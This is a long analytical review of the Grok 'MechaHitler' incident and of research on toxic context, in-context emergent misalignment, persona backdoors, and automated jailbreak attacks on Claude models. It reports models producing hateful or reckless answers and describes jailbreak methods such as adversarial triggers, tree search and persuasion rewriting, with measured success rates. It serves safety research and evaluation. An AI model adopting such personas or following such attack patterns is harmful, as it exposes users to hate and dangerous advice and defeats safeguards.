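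xAI's published account therefore supports the narrow claim about the update and not the broader one about the model. The likeliest explanation is that the instructions set off a weakness that training had left in Grok or put there.

### The missing experiment

The dispute could be settled by replaying the threads of 8 July to different models. Let r(m, s) be the share of hateful replies that a model m gives to those threads with a set of instructions s. xAI's ablations presumably compared

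r(Grok of 8 July, with the lines) and r(Grok of 8 July, without the lines)

A large difference shows that the lines mattered for that model. To show that the model was not at fault, xAI would also have to give the same lines and threads to other models, such as June's Grok and a competitor's model, and find similar rates of hateful replies. Suppose, for illustration, that the lines raised the July model's rate from 0.1% to 5%. If they also raised the other models' rates to 5%, xAI would be right, and every developer would have to worry about such instructions. If the other models stayed near 0.1%, the July model would be the problem. And if the July model often produced hateful replies even without the lines, the code change would not be the main cause.

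This needs the complete context of each reply, including search results and hidden text, enough repetitions to measure small rates, and a record of what xAI changed in the model around 4 July. Outsiders have none of these. They could not even check the instructions used during the incident. Willison found that the blamed line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published system prompts. xAI had begun publishing those prompts after the "white genocide" replies so that the public could inspect them.

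### The ban, the complaint and the return

Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* describes this as the country's first ban on an AI technology. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the incident contributed.

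xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse. It also published a new system prompt. This told Grok to treat the opinions of X users, and not only those of the media, as biased, which directly addresses the copying. Grok could still make politically incorrect claims if it had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The New York Times found that xAI restored an earlier version of that permission on 15 July, a week after removing it.

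xAI launched Grok 4 about a day after the public bot stopped writing text, a launch it had planned before the incident. By 12 July Grok was posting on X again. Willison noted that Grok 4 came without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's testing and limits. There was little reason to delay a different model if the fault lay only in some old code. But if the fault lay in how xAI trained its models, Grok 4 might have had the same weakness, and nobody outside the company could tell without published test results.

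Grok 4 soon called itself MechaHitler as well, for a simpler reason. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the jokes about the earlier incident. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity.

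## Experiments with toxic text and bad examples in the prompt

Since 2019, researchers have put hostile text or bad examples in a model's prompt, left its weights unchanged, and counted the bad answers. These experiments are simpler than what happened to Grok in July 2025, but outsiders can't replay the threads Grok was reading. In the experiments, researchers know everything in the context, so they can change one part at a time and see which parts matter.

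### Triggers found by search

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that make a model fail no matter what text follows. One of their targets was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no safety training. A search program started with a meaningless string and repeatedly swapped its tokens for others that made racist text more probable. The researchers needed only thirty examples of racist sentences to guide the search, and they wrote these themselves.

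The search produced a string of six tokens that reads as nonsense. The researchers put it in front of the smallest version of GPT-2 and read 100 outputs. Sixty-three contained an explicitly racist statement, and 98 were offensive or about race. The string included the name of a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 outputs. The full string also worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, although the search had never used that version.

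Finding such a string takes skill and access to a model's weights, but anyone can then paste it in front of their own text. Wallace and colleagues saw this as a large part of the danger. In this respect, triggers were an early form of universal jailbreak. We learn less from them about abusive users, since nobody types such a string by accident.

### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested models on ordinary sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence with Perspective API, a commercial program that websites use to detect toxic comments. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale, so toxic sentences were far more common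 in their set than they are online. They then split each sentence in half, used the first half, about 12 tokens, as the prompt, and had each model continue it for up to 20 tokens.

Each model continued every prompt 25 times. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, uses only the worst of the 25 scores, t₁ to t₂₅:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(t₁, …, t₂₅)

A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

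Across five models, expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 after toxic prompts and from 0.49 to 0.58 after harmless ones. GPT-3, the largest of the five, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and for 50% of the harmless ones. A model without safety training could therefore produce toxic text even after a harmless prompt, though a toxic prompt made this much more likely.

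Both measures use the worst of 25 continuations, so they overstate what one user would see. If every prompt of a given kind carried the same risk, GPT-3's 87% would mean about an 8% chance per continuation, and its 50% about 3%. But some prompts were much worse than others. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew a continuation scoring at least 0.9 from every model they tested, including models they had modified to be less toxic.

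The people who wrote these sentences behaved differently from the models. When the first half of a sentence was toxic, the second half was on average slightly less toxic than usual. Some of this comes from how the researchers chose the sentences, because a highly toxic sentence with a mild first half must have a toxic second half. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a later Google model, notes this sampling effect but still reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts.

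The scorer is known to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the scorer on 80%.

They also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on web text that the scorer had rated harmless cut the toxicity probability after toxic prompts from 88% to 59%. Blocking a list of swear words cut it only to 81%, which suggests that much of the toxicity did not depend on swearing. Steering the model's internal states towards harmless text cut it to 49%, but this method was so slow that they gave it 10 attempts per prompt instead of 25, and fewer attempts alone would lower the maximum.

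### Hateful posts and chat models

Current chatbots have had safety training, which those five models lacked. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two measures to newer models. Toxic prompts still often led to toxic output, but less often in models that developers had fine-tuned to avoid it.

Continuing half a sentence is also quite unlike what a chatbot does when someone sends it a hateful post. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, where they gave six models dialogues in which one speaker makes a hateful remark and the model writes the other speaker's reply. They tested the models in English and four other languages common in Singapore, with about 1,600 to 2,600 remarks in each. In one version the model saw only the remark, and in the other it first saw two example dialogues in which the second speaker replied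 with hate.

The remark alone had little effect. Five of the six models replied hatefully to fewer than 0.4% of the English remarks, and the sixth to 2.9%. The effect of adding the two examples varied widely by model. For SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, the rate of hateful replies rose from 0.3% to 8.8% in English and from 0.9% to 61.5% in Chinese. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in English and from 1.6% to 14.3% in Chinese. GPT-4o mini stayed below 0.6% in every language.

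GPT-4o mini graded all the replies, including its own, so its good result should be checked with a different grader. The other five models are small, and all six date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison within each model is still informative. One hateful post barely changed the replies, but two examples of answering hate with hate changed some models' replies a lot, which suggests that those models were copying the example replies more than the posts.

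### Bad examples and unrelated questions

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) asked whether bad examples in the prompt could have the same effect without training. Other researchers had earlier tried this on GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code and found no such effect.

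The new study tested 11 models from four families: Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen. In the main experiment, each prompt contained 16 questions with answers, all on medicine, all on personal finance or all on extreme sports. The questions were innocent, but the answers gave reckless advice, such as putting a child's education savings into cryptocurrency. The prompt ended with a question on a different subject, taken from a set of 48 that included how to treat a hangover and whether humans should control AI. The researchers left out any test questions that overlapped with the subject of the examples, because a model could fail those just by giving more of the same advice.

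GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. With no examples in the prompt, only one answer from all the models met this definition. It was Gemini 3 Pro's advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn, which on inspection was unfriendly but legal.

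With 16 reckless examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. The rate was between 9.9% and 12.5% for the other three Gemini models, 6.4% for both Grok models, 1.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 1.1% for Qwen3 Max. Two smaller Qwen models gave no misaligned answers.

Harmless examples also had this effect. When the researchers replaced the reckless advice with harmless falsehoods, such as popular myths, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24.2%. This is the top of the 1% to 24% range that Afonin and colleagues give as their headline result. The range covers only the models that were affected, and one of the Qwen models stayed at zero in both experiments. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also varied with the type of falsehood, from 3.1% for simple errors of logic to 32.6% for conspiracy theories.

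Two examples in the prompt were enough to produce some misaligned answers. With two myths in its prompt, one about bullfighting and one about the brain, Gemini 3 Pro suggested that a user who wanted to make money quickly gamble their savings at a casino. In the two models tested with different numbers of examples, the rate of misaligned answers generally rose between 2 examples and 32.

Bad examples lost most of their effect when the researchers mixed them with good ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 7.9% when three quarters of the 16 statements were false, and 1.6% when a quarter were false. The researchers accept that their main experiment probably overestimates the practical risk. An ordinary thread with a few vile posts is more like the mixed case, although the users goading Grok in July 2025 had a strong incentive to leave out good examples.

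Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the researchers conclude that they are typically more susceptible. Of nine same-family pairs, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower one in one, and three were too close to call. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because in three of the five pairs the larger model was Qwen3 Max at about 1% and the smaller one was at zero. The other two both compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, which may differ in more than size. Still, Google's strongest model in the test was also the easiest to mislead, so greater ability can't be expected to fix the problem by itself.

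### Safety against the pattern

Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this did not protect them. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate was 1.8% without reasoning and 4.5% with it, though the difference was within the margin of error. The reasoning behind misaligned answers often mentioned the danger, with 67% of these texts containing words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In one case, a user with no training planned to go scuba diving alone. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning stated that a safety warning would break the pattern of wrong answers, and it answered that nothing bad would happen. On another run of the same question, it listed burst lungs and drowning as risks.

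Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between two things that training rewards, giving safe answers and following patterns in the context. If they are right, a short instruction about which to put first should change the result. They added one to the start of the prompt, with 16 harmless falsehoods as examples, and got these rates of misaligned answers:

| Model | No instruction | Told to prioritize safety | Told to prioritize the context |
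|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The instruction to prioritize safety lowered the rate in all four models, and the opposite instruction raised it in three. Grok 4's rate changed least under either instruction. These results support the explanation, and operators can add the safety instruction to their system prompts as an easy precaution. But the experiment didn't test attempts to defeat the instruction, and an attacker who can add examples to a prompt can usually also add instructions.

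People also checked the automatic grader on 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its grades matched theirs on 91% to 93% of the answers, and nearly all its mistakes were misaligned answers graded as acceptable. The true rates of misalignment are therefore probably higher than the reported ones, at least for that model.

### Text to continue and text to read

The examples in that study looked like a chatbot's own earlier answers, unlike posts that a chatbot fetches from a website. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that this difference can be decisive. They presented the same harmful answers to a model in different ways and then asked it unrelated questions.

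Most of their tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and sets of eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports. The model's replies to the unrelated questions were misaligned about 30% of the time when the prompt presented the harmful answers as ones the assistant had already given, but less than 1% of the time when it presented them as documents to consult. The gap appeared in all ten sets for each subject.

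An instruction could remove the protection. When financial advice was presented as documents, the rate was 0%, but it rose to 68% when the researchers told the model to continue in the style of those documents. xAI says it had given Grok a similar instruction, to reflect the tone of the thread, before Grok's posts of July 2025. Such an instruction is not enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues found that harmful content was necessary for the effect, though not sufficient.

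Grok 4.1 was misled by harmful text in its own earlier answers but largely resisted the same text when a software tool returned it, whereas Gemini followed it in both cases. Several other leading models showed no difference between examples and documents. So far, the strongest evidence that bad examples spoil unrelated answers comes from Gemini, with weaker effects in Grok, so it would be wrong to quote 30% as a property of language models in general.

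These results are fairly encouraging for a product that reads public posts. A model can read vile text without imitating it, provided that the product presents the text as material to work on and the operator doesn't ask for imitation. The protection is weaker in a long public thread, where the chatbot may have written some of the vile posts itself.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Text in the prompt can also give a model a persona, a character whose voice and opinions it adopts. In an informal post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe giving Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Hitler's life. Each answer was true and harmless, such as a birthplace or a taste in music, and none named him. With about six of these facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, it usually did, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions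 had fallen from 92 to 53.

The fall was smaller, from 91 to 74, on a broader set of 38 questions, many of which a persona would barely affect. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, even with 32 facts. It was much more susceptible to a different character, the killer robot from the *Terminator* films, and answered as the evil version of that robot 44% of the time after a single example.

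Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had almost no effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues infer that the facts must point to a character that already appears often in the training data. The model can then adopt that whole character, including opinions that aren't in the prompt.

The post reports early results from a few models, graded by another model, so the exact numbers may not hold up. But it exposes a gap in defences that look for toxic text, since a filter for offensive language wouldn't block a list of somebody's favourite composers. The researchers also created a backdoor without any training, so that the model answered as Hitler when a question carried a formatting tag and much more like a normal assistant when it didn't.

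### The Bayesian account

The mixture model of Wolf and colleagues predicts the sudden change after a handful of facts, if we think of its ill-behaved part, P₋, as a bad persona and its well-behaved part, P₊, as the normal assistant. Each text in the context multiplies the odds of the bad persona.

The arithmetic is easier with logarithms, because multiplication becomes addition. A nat is the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. A post that carries 3 nats of evidence for the bad persona is e³, or about 20, times as likely under that persona as under the good one. Suppose that the odds of the bad persona start at one in a million, and that every post carries 3 nats. After n posts,

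log-odds = ln(0.000001) + 3n ≈ −13.8 + 3n

and the probability of the bad persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). This gives 0.04% after two posts, 0.8% after three, 14% after four, 77% after five and 98.5% after six.

The behaviour seems to change suddenly even though the evidence grows steadily. A tester who stopped at two posts would see about one failure in 2,500 attempts and might reasonably call the model safe.

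These figures assume that the model behaves like such a mixture and that each post adds the same amount of evidence, no matter how many similar posts came before it.

### What the theorem proves

In their theorem that some prompt can elicit any behaviour with a probability above zero, Wolf and colleagues also give a prompt length that is enough. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the average score of P₋ is never above some negative number γ. They also assume that sentences drawn from P₋ carry on average more than β nats of evidence each. Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

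(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where α is the starting weight of P₋. With α at one in a million, β at 3 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 5.8, so six sentences are enough. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, a developer can make bad behaviour extremely rare and still leave it within reach of a short prompt.

In the same framework, generating n answers and showing the user only the best one adds just ln n to the bracket. Choosing the best of a thousand answers would force an attacker to write two or three more sentences in the example above. Conversation helps more, because if an attacker starts gently, the model's polite replies stay in the context as evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh.

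The researchers tried this on Llama 2 13B, a safety-trained model from 2023. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. After about three sentences of text written by the bad copy, the original began to behave badly too, which was close to what they had predicted from their estimates of α and β. Adding a standard system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

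They also found that β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the same kind of model without safety training. This suggests that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger on purpose. For example, using invented numbers, a model with α at one in a hundred and β at 0.6 reaches even odds after about eight sentences. If training changed these to one in a million and 3, the model would be far safer for ordinary users but would reach even odds after about five sentences. Wolf and colleagues leave this trade-off as a conjecture, and their measurements used substitutes for the real parts of the model.

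### Where the account may fail

The assumption that every post adds the same evidence is the easiest to doubt. Ten versions of one insult don't say ten times as much about the speaker as a single one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), whose model fits the persona results well, has the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula for a different task:

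log-odds = b + γN^(1−a)

In this formula, b is the starting log-odds, N is the amount of context, γ is the strength of the evidence (not the score limit in the theorem), and a is a number between 0 and 1 that increases the more successive texts repeat one another. If a is 0.5, the bad persona in the worked example reaches even odds after about 21 posts instead of five. The theorem can still hold, since Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of their assumption also works, but the attacker needs more text.

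The amount of evidence in a post also depends on the text and where it appears in the prompt. *Stories in Space* (2026) concludes that a Bayesian account can explain how models respond to free text in simple cases, but that the evidence varies enormously from one text to another. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a single figure such as 3 nats can mislead. Well-behaved assistants have to read nasty documents about as often as badly behaved ones do, so a nasty document can provide almost no evidence about which of them is answering. The same words can provide several nats if they appear to be an answer the assistant has already given.

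It is also unclear what happens inside the model. In the Bayesian account, bad examples make the model more like a bad character. In Afonin and colleagues' account, the model follows a pattern even while describing the result as harmful in its reasoning. Both accounts predict more bad answers after more bad examples, so counting answers can't easily distinguish them. The effect of the instruction to prioritize safety is compatible with either. If we treat Gemini 3 Pro's rates as probabilities of a bad persona, the fall from 24.2% to 1.2% is a drop of about 3.3 nats in log-odds, roughly the effect of one post in the worked example. An attacker could then cancel the instruction with one more bad example. If the instruction instead determines which aim the model puts first, extra examples might have little effect. Testing more examples with the instruction in place would help to decide between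 the accounts.

The theorem also doesn't show how models compare in practice. It applies to a model that fails after five posts and to one that fails after five million, provided that both meet its assumptions. If each post carried only a hundred-thousandth of a nat, the worked example would need about 1.4 million posts to reach even odds, which is far more text than most models can take in at once. Models differed widely in this way in the experiments. Two hateful examples made SEA-LION hateful in most of its Chinese replies but had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini. Before release, a developer can measure how many hostile posts its model withstands, and that number is more useful for deciding whether to deploy the model than a proof that some prompt would eventually work.

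## Automated attacks on Claude models in 2026 and how success is counted

Attackers can use a second language model to rewrite a prompt after each refusal, for as long as somebody pays for the computing. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models this way: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. The models resisted most of the attacks but gave 3,217 harmful answers in total. Franco, who heads an AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, concludes that even the best-tested models are "reliably breakable". Whether that conclusion is fair depends heavily on how one counts successful attacks.

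### Four types of attack

The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, crime, hate and harassment, and child safety. Franco used four types of attack. Persuasion rewrote a request once to make it sound legitimate. Iterative rewriting used each refusal to improve the next prompt, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. Tree search tried several rewrites at a time and developed only the most promising, for up to three rounds. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, did not adapt to the model's replies.

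While the attacks ran, a scoring model flagged answers that looked harmful. Five other language models, each from a different company, then evaluated every flagged answer. Franco counted a success only if at least four of them classified the answer as harmful. An attempt is one attack on one request, however many prompts the attack used. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of harmful answers in brackets.

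| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% (667) | 5.02% (393) | 8.75% (685) |
| Persuasion | 3.00% (235) | 0.42% (33) | 7.63% (597) |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% (333) | 4.70% (177) | not run |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% (80) | 0.04% (17) | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% (902) | 2.72% (426) | 8.19% (1,282) |
| Total harmful answers | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

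The fairest comparison of the three models uses only tree search and persuasion, which Franco ran on every request for all of them. By that measure, Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, but the point release, Fable 5.1, was less robust than either. The totals understate this decline, making Fable 5.1 look about as easy to break as Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four types of attack. Dividing each total by all the attempts behind it exaggerates the decline, giving 2.0% for Opus 4.8, 0.9% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, because about 47,000 of the roughly 67,000 attempts on each older model were disguises that almost never worked.

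Most successful attacks didn't take long. Tree search runs for three rounds, and the first produced just over half of its successes against both Fable models. Persuasion, which has only one round, worked nearly as often as tree search against Fable 5.1.

### Where each model failed

Attacks combining tree search and persuasion succeeded in 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 also had the highest attack success rate for child safety, at 10.8%, about twice that of the other two models.

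Fable 5.1 was the worst of the three models in seven categories. Its rate was 13.5% for crime and 12.6% for the category covering hate speech, harassment and discrimination. Among the subcategories, it gave harmful answers in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and 27.4% of attempts to get insulting or harassing text. The newest model was therefore the easiest to get abuse from, but these attackers were asking for abuse, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to an angry user.

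Franco argues that the safest model depends on what people will ask it. His figures support this for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, but Fable 5 had the lowest rate in nine of the ten categories and almost tied for the lowest in the tenth, child safety. Fable 5 still had weak points, including misinformation, where its rate was 21.7%.

### Did the point release make Fable easier to break?

Fable 5's good result is partly due to empty replies, which it returned in 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 is clearly weaker against persuasion, but that most of its apparent decline against tree search comes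 from answering more often.

For a decision about release, though, an empty reply prevents harm just as effectively as a polite refusal, so the unadjusted rates better indicate what an attacker could get. The adjustment would matter if Fable 5 also returned nothing to harmless requests. The study included no harmless requests, so its results can't show how much the empty replies would affect ordinary users.

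A more serious weakness in the comparison between the two Fable models is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer model to write the attacks. He argues that a better attacker would have raised success rates about evenly across attack types, whereas the rise was far larger for persuasion. This argument isn't strong, because a better attacker might help most when it has only one chance to persuade, while a search gives a weaker attacker several. He also notes that Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better than Fable 5 on child safety, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but he has not done so. He stands by the direction of the change but not its size.

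The scoring model that guided tree search also changed. The five judges confirmed 94% of the answers flagged for Fable 5.1, against 60% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases, and the judges never saw any answers it missed. Fable 5.1's true rate under tree search could therefore be higher than 8.75%.

Franco tested the models through an API, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that an operator might add, so none of these rates was measured on a finished product.

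### Errors of automated judges

The five judges disagreed widely about the 6,840 flagged answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three labeled between 58% and 66%. Under the four-of-five rule, an answer can count as harmful even if Gemini does not label it harmful. If all five had to agree, answers that Gemini did not label harmful would be excluded, and the combined rate for Opus 4.8 would fall from 5.8% to 1.4%.

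Franco read a small sample of confirmed answers himself, but nobody has checked a large sample by hand. About a fifth of the answers he read opened like refusals but then gave the requested content. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts such answers as jailbreaks, and a judge that reads only the first line would miss them. But a charity for abuse victims might publish a similar list, so people could reasonably disagree about some of these cases.

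Some of the requests used to test models are not clearly harmful, so a model can get a high attack success rate by answering them without doing anything wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly forbidden requests to Llama 2, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they considered only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered. They considered two clearly acceptable and seven borderline. Judges can also be biased against a particular model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

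Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested their automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* by comparing its results with human labels for 600 answers from four models. The judge flagged 2.3% of the answers that people labeled harmless and missed 23.6% of those they labeled harmful.

The effect of these errors depends on how robust the model is. If a model gives harmful answers half the time, this judge would report 0.764 × 50% + 0.023 × 50%, or about 39%, making the model look safer than it is. If a model never gives a harmful answer, the judge would still report 2.3%, almost as high as Fable 5's combined rate of 2.7% in Franco's study, although he used stricter judging. Testing a robust model therefore requires a much more accurate judge than testing a fragile one.

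### One set of attacks, counted seven ways

The next table covers only Franco's tree-search and persuasion attempts, counted differently. The last two rows are calculated from his results.

| What counts as success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive prompt works, four of five judges agree | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search works, four of five judges agree | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
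| Either attack, at least one judge | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Either attack, at least four judges | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Either attack, all five judges | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Either attack, at least four judges, cybersecurity and child safety only | 10.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Tree search works on at least one of 50 random requests, four of five judges agree | 98.8% | 92.4% | 99.0% |

The same model can look quite safe or almost certain to fail, depending on how success is counted. Fable 5.1's attack success rate is 3.1% if we count only two serious categories and 99.0% if an attacker can try 50 requests and needs just one to work. The last row applies the formula for repeated attempts to each model's tree-search rate. Because the attacker picks requests at random from the set, the calculation doesn't assume that repeated attempts at a single request are independent.

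Franco's phrase "reliably breakable" thus fits an attacker who would accept any harmful answer, such as a troll who wants an embarrassing screenshot, but not someone who needs help with one particular crime, since tree search failed on more than nine in ten requests.

The ranking changes too. Opus 4.8 is the worst of the three models if one judge is enough to count an attack as successful, but Fable 5.1 is the worst if four must agree. When only cybersecurity and child safety count, Fable 5.1 does almost the same as Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 does much worse than both.

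Those two categories are only a rough substitute for severity, and choosing others would change the figures. Child safety, for example, includes bypassing an age check as well as far worse things. The judges decided whether each answer was harmful, but they didn't estimate how much damage it could do or check whether a web search would turn up the same content, and changing the judging rule can't supply that information.

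### Harmful text that a test never sees

A test also covers only the answers that the model happens to give. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) looked at other answers it could have given. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, all four had an attack success rate of 0%.

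The researchers then followed the less probable paths. Starting from a prompt x, they built a tree of possible replies, keeping at most the two most probable tokens at each step. At a depth of eight tokens, the tree has up to 2⁸ = 256 branches. Another model judged which branches were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of those:

H(x) = sum of P(y | x) over every branch y judged harmful

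They call H(x) the bounded harm reachability of the prompt. If it is 0.2, greedy decoding may still refuse every time, but ordinary random sampling would take a harmful path about once in five tries. To account for an attacker who rewrites the prompt q times, they take the highest H(x) among the original and the rewrites and call it generative-attack susceptibility.

On requests that had not been rewritten, the susceptibility score was 0.002 for Llama, 0.004 for both Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral. This was a hundredfold range among models that had all appeared perfectly safe. The researchers then applied 18 standard jailbreak templates to each request. The usual success rate, which counted a request as broken if any template ever worked, was 100% for Mistral and both Qwen models and 76.7% for Llama. The susceptibility scores were 0.144 for Llama, 0.782 for Mistral, 0.906 for the smaller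 Qwen and 0.907 for the larger. Mistral was by far the most fragile model without an attack but less fragile than either Qwen model under one, so a developer would need to measure susceptibility in both conditions.

Eight tokens are only the start of an answer, so the score may partly measure how readily a model begins to comply, and a model that begins to comply can still end up giving a harmless answer. To test the score, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template. In every model, combinations with higher scores tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest score for each request worked 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random.

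The score was much less reliable for identifying successful attacks. In one experiment on a small DeepSeek model, 73.3% of the searches guided by the score found a working jailbreak, but when the score was also used to select which prompt to submit, only 31.7% submitted a working one. The score is therefore more useful for guiding a search for attacks than for judging whether a model is safe. Computing it also requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

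An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's choice of tokens more random, the average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose, because some previously safe requests now had a small chance of producing one.

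### The attacker's budget

Neither a success rate nor a probability shows what an attack costs. Computer security has long rated defences by the work needed to get past them, and Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to language models. They measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, the number of operations is roughly

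2 × N × L

The researchers add up the operations an attack uses, including those of any second model that rewrites prompts. For example, a 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations. The researchers then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against this total. The curve can be summarized by the computation needed to succeed on half the requests.

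The tests covered ten small open models, with up to ten steps per request. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, iterative rewriting succeeded on 97% of requests and ready-made templates on 94%. Templates reached half the requests with 22.8 trillion operations, while rewriting needed 38.9 trillion, so an attacker with little compute would start with templates.

As with Fable 5.1, later versions weren't always more robust. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has public versions from each stage of its training. After the first stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers, iterative rewriting never broke half the requests within ten steps. After two more stages, iterative rewriting broke half of them with 72.4 trillion operations. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3 4B, increased the compute needed for templates and iterative rewriting, but an attack that uses the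 model's weights broke 67% of requests afterwards, up from 36%.

Measuring attacks by computation can make large models look more robust than they are. The weight-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to break half the requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model rather than from better resistance. An attacker on a hosted service doesn't run the model and pays the provider's prices, so for commercial models the cost in dollars is more informative.

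### Comparing developers

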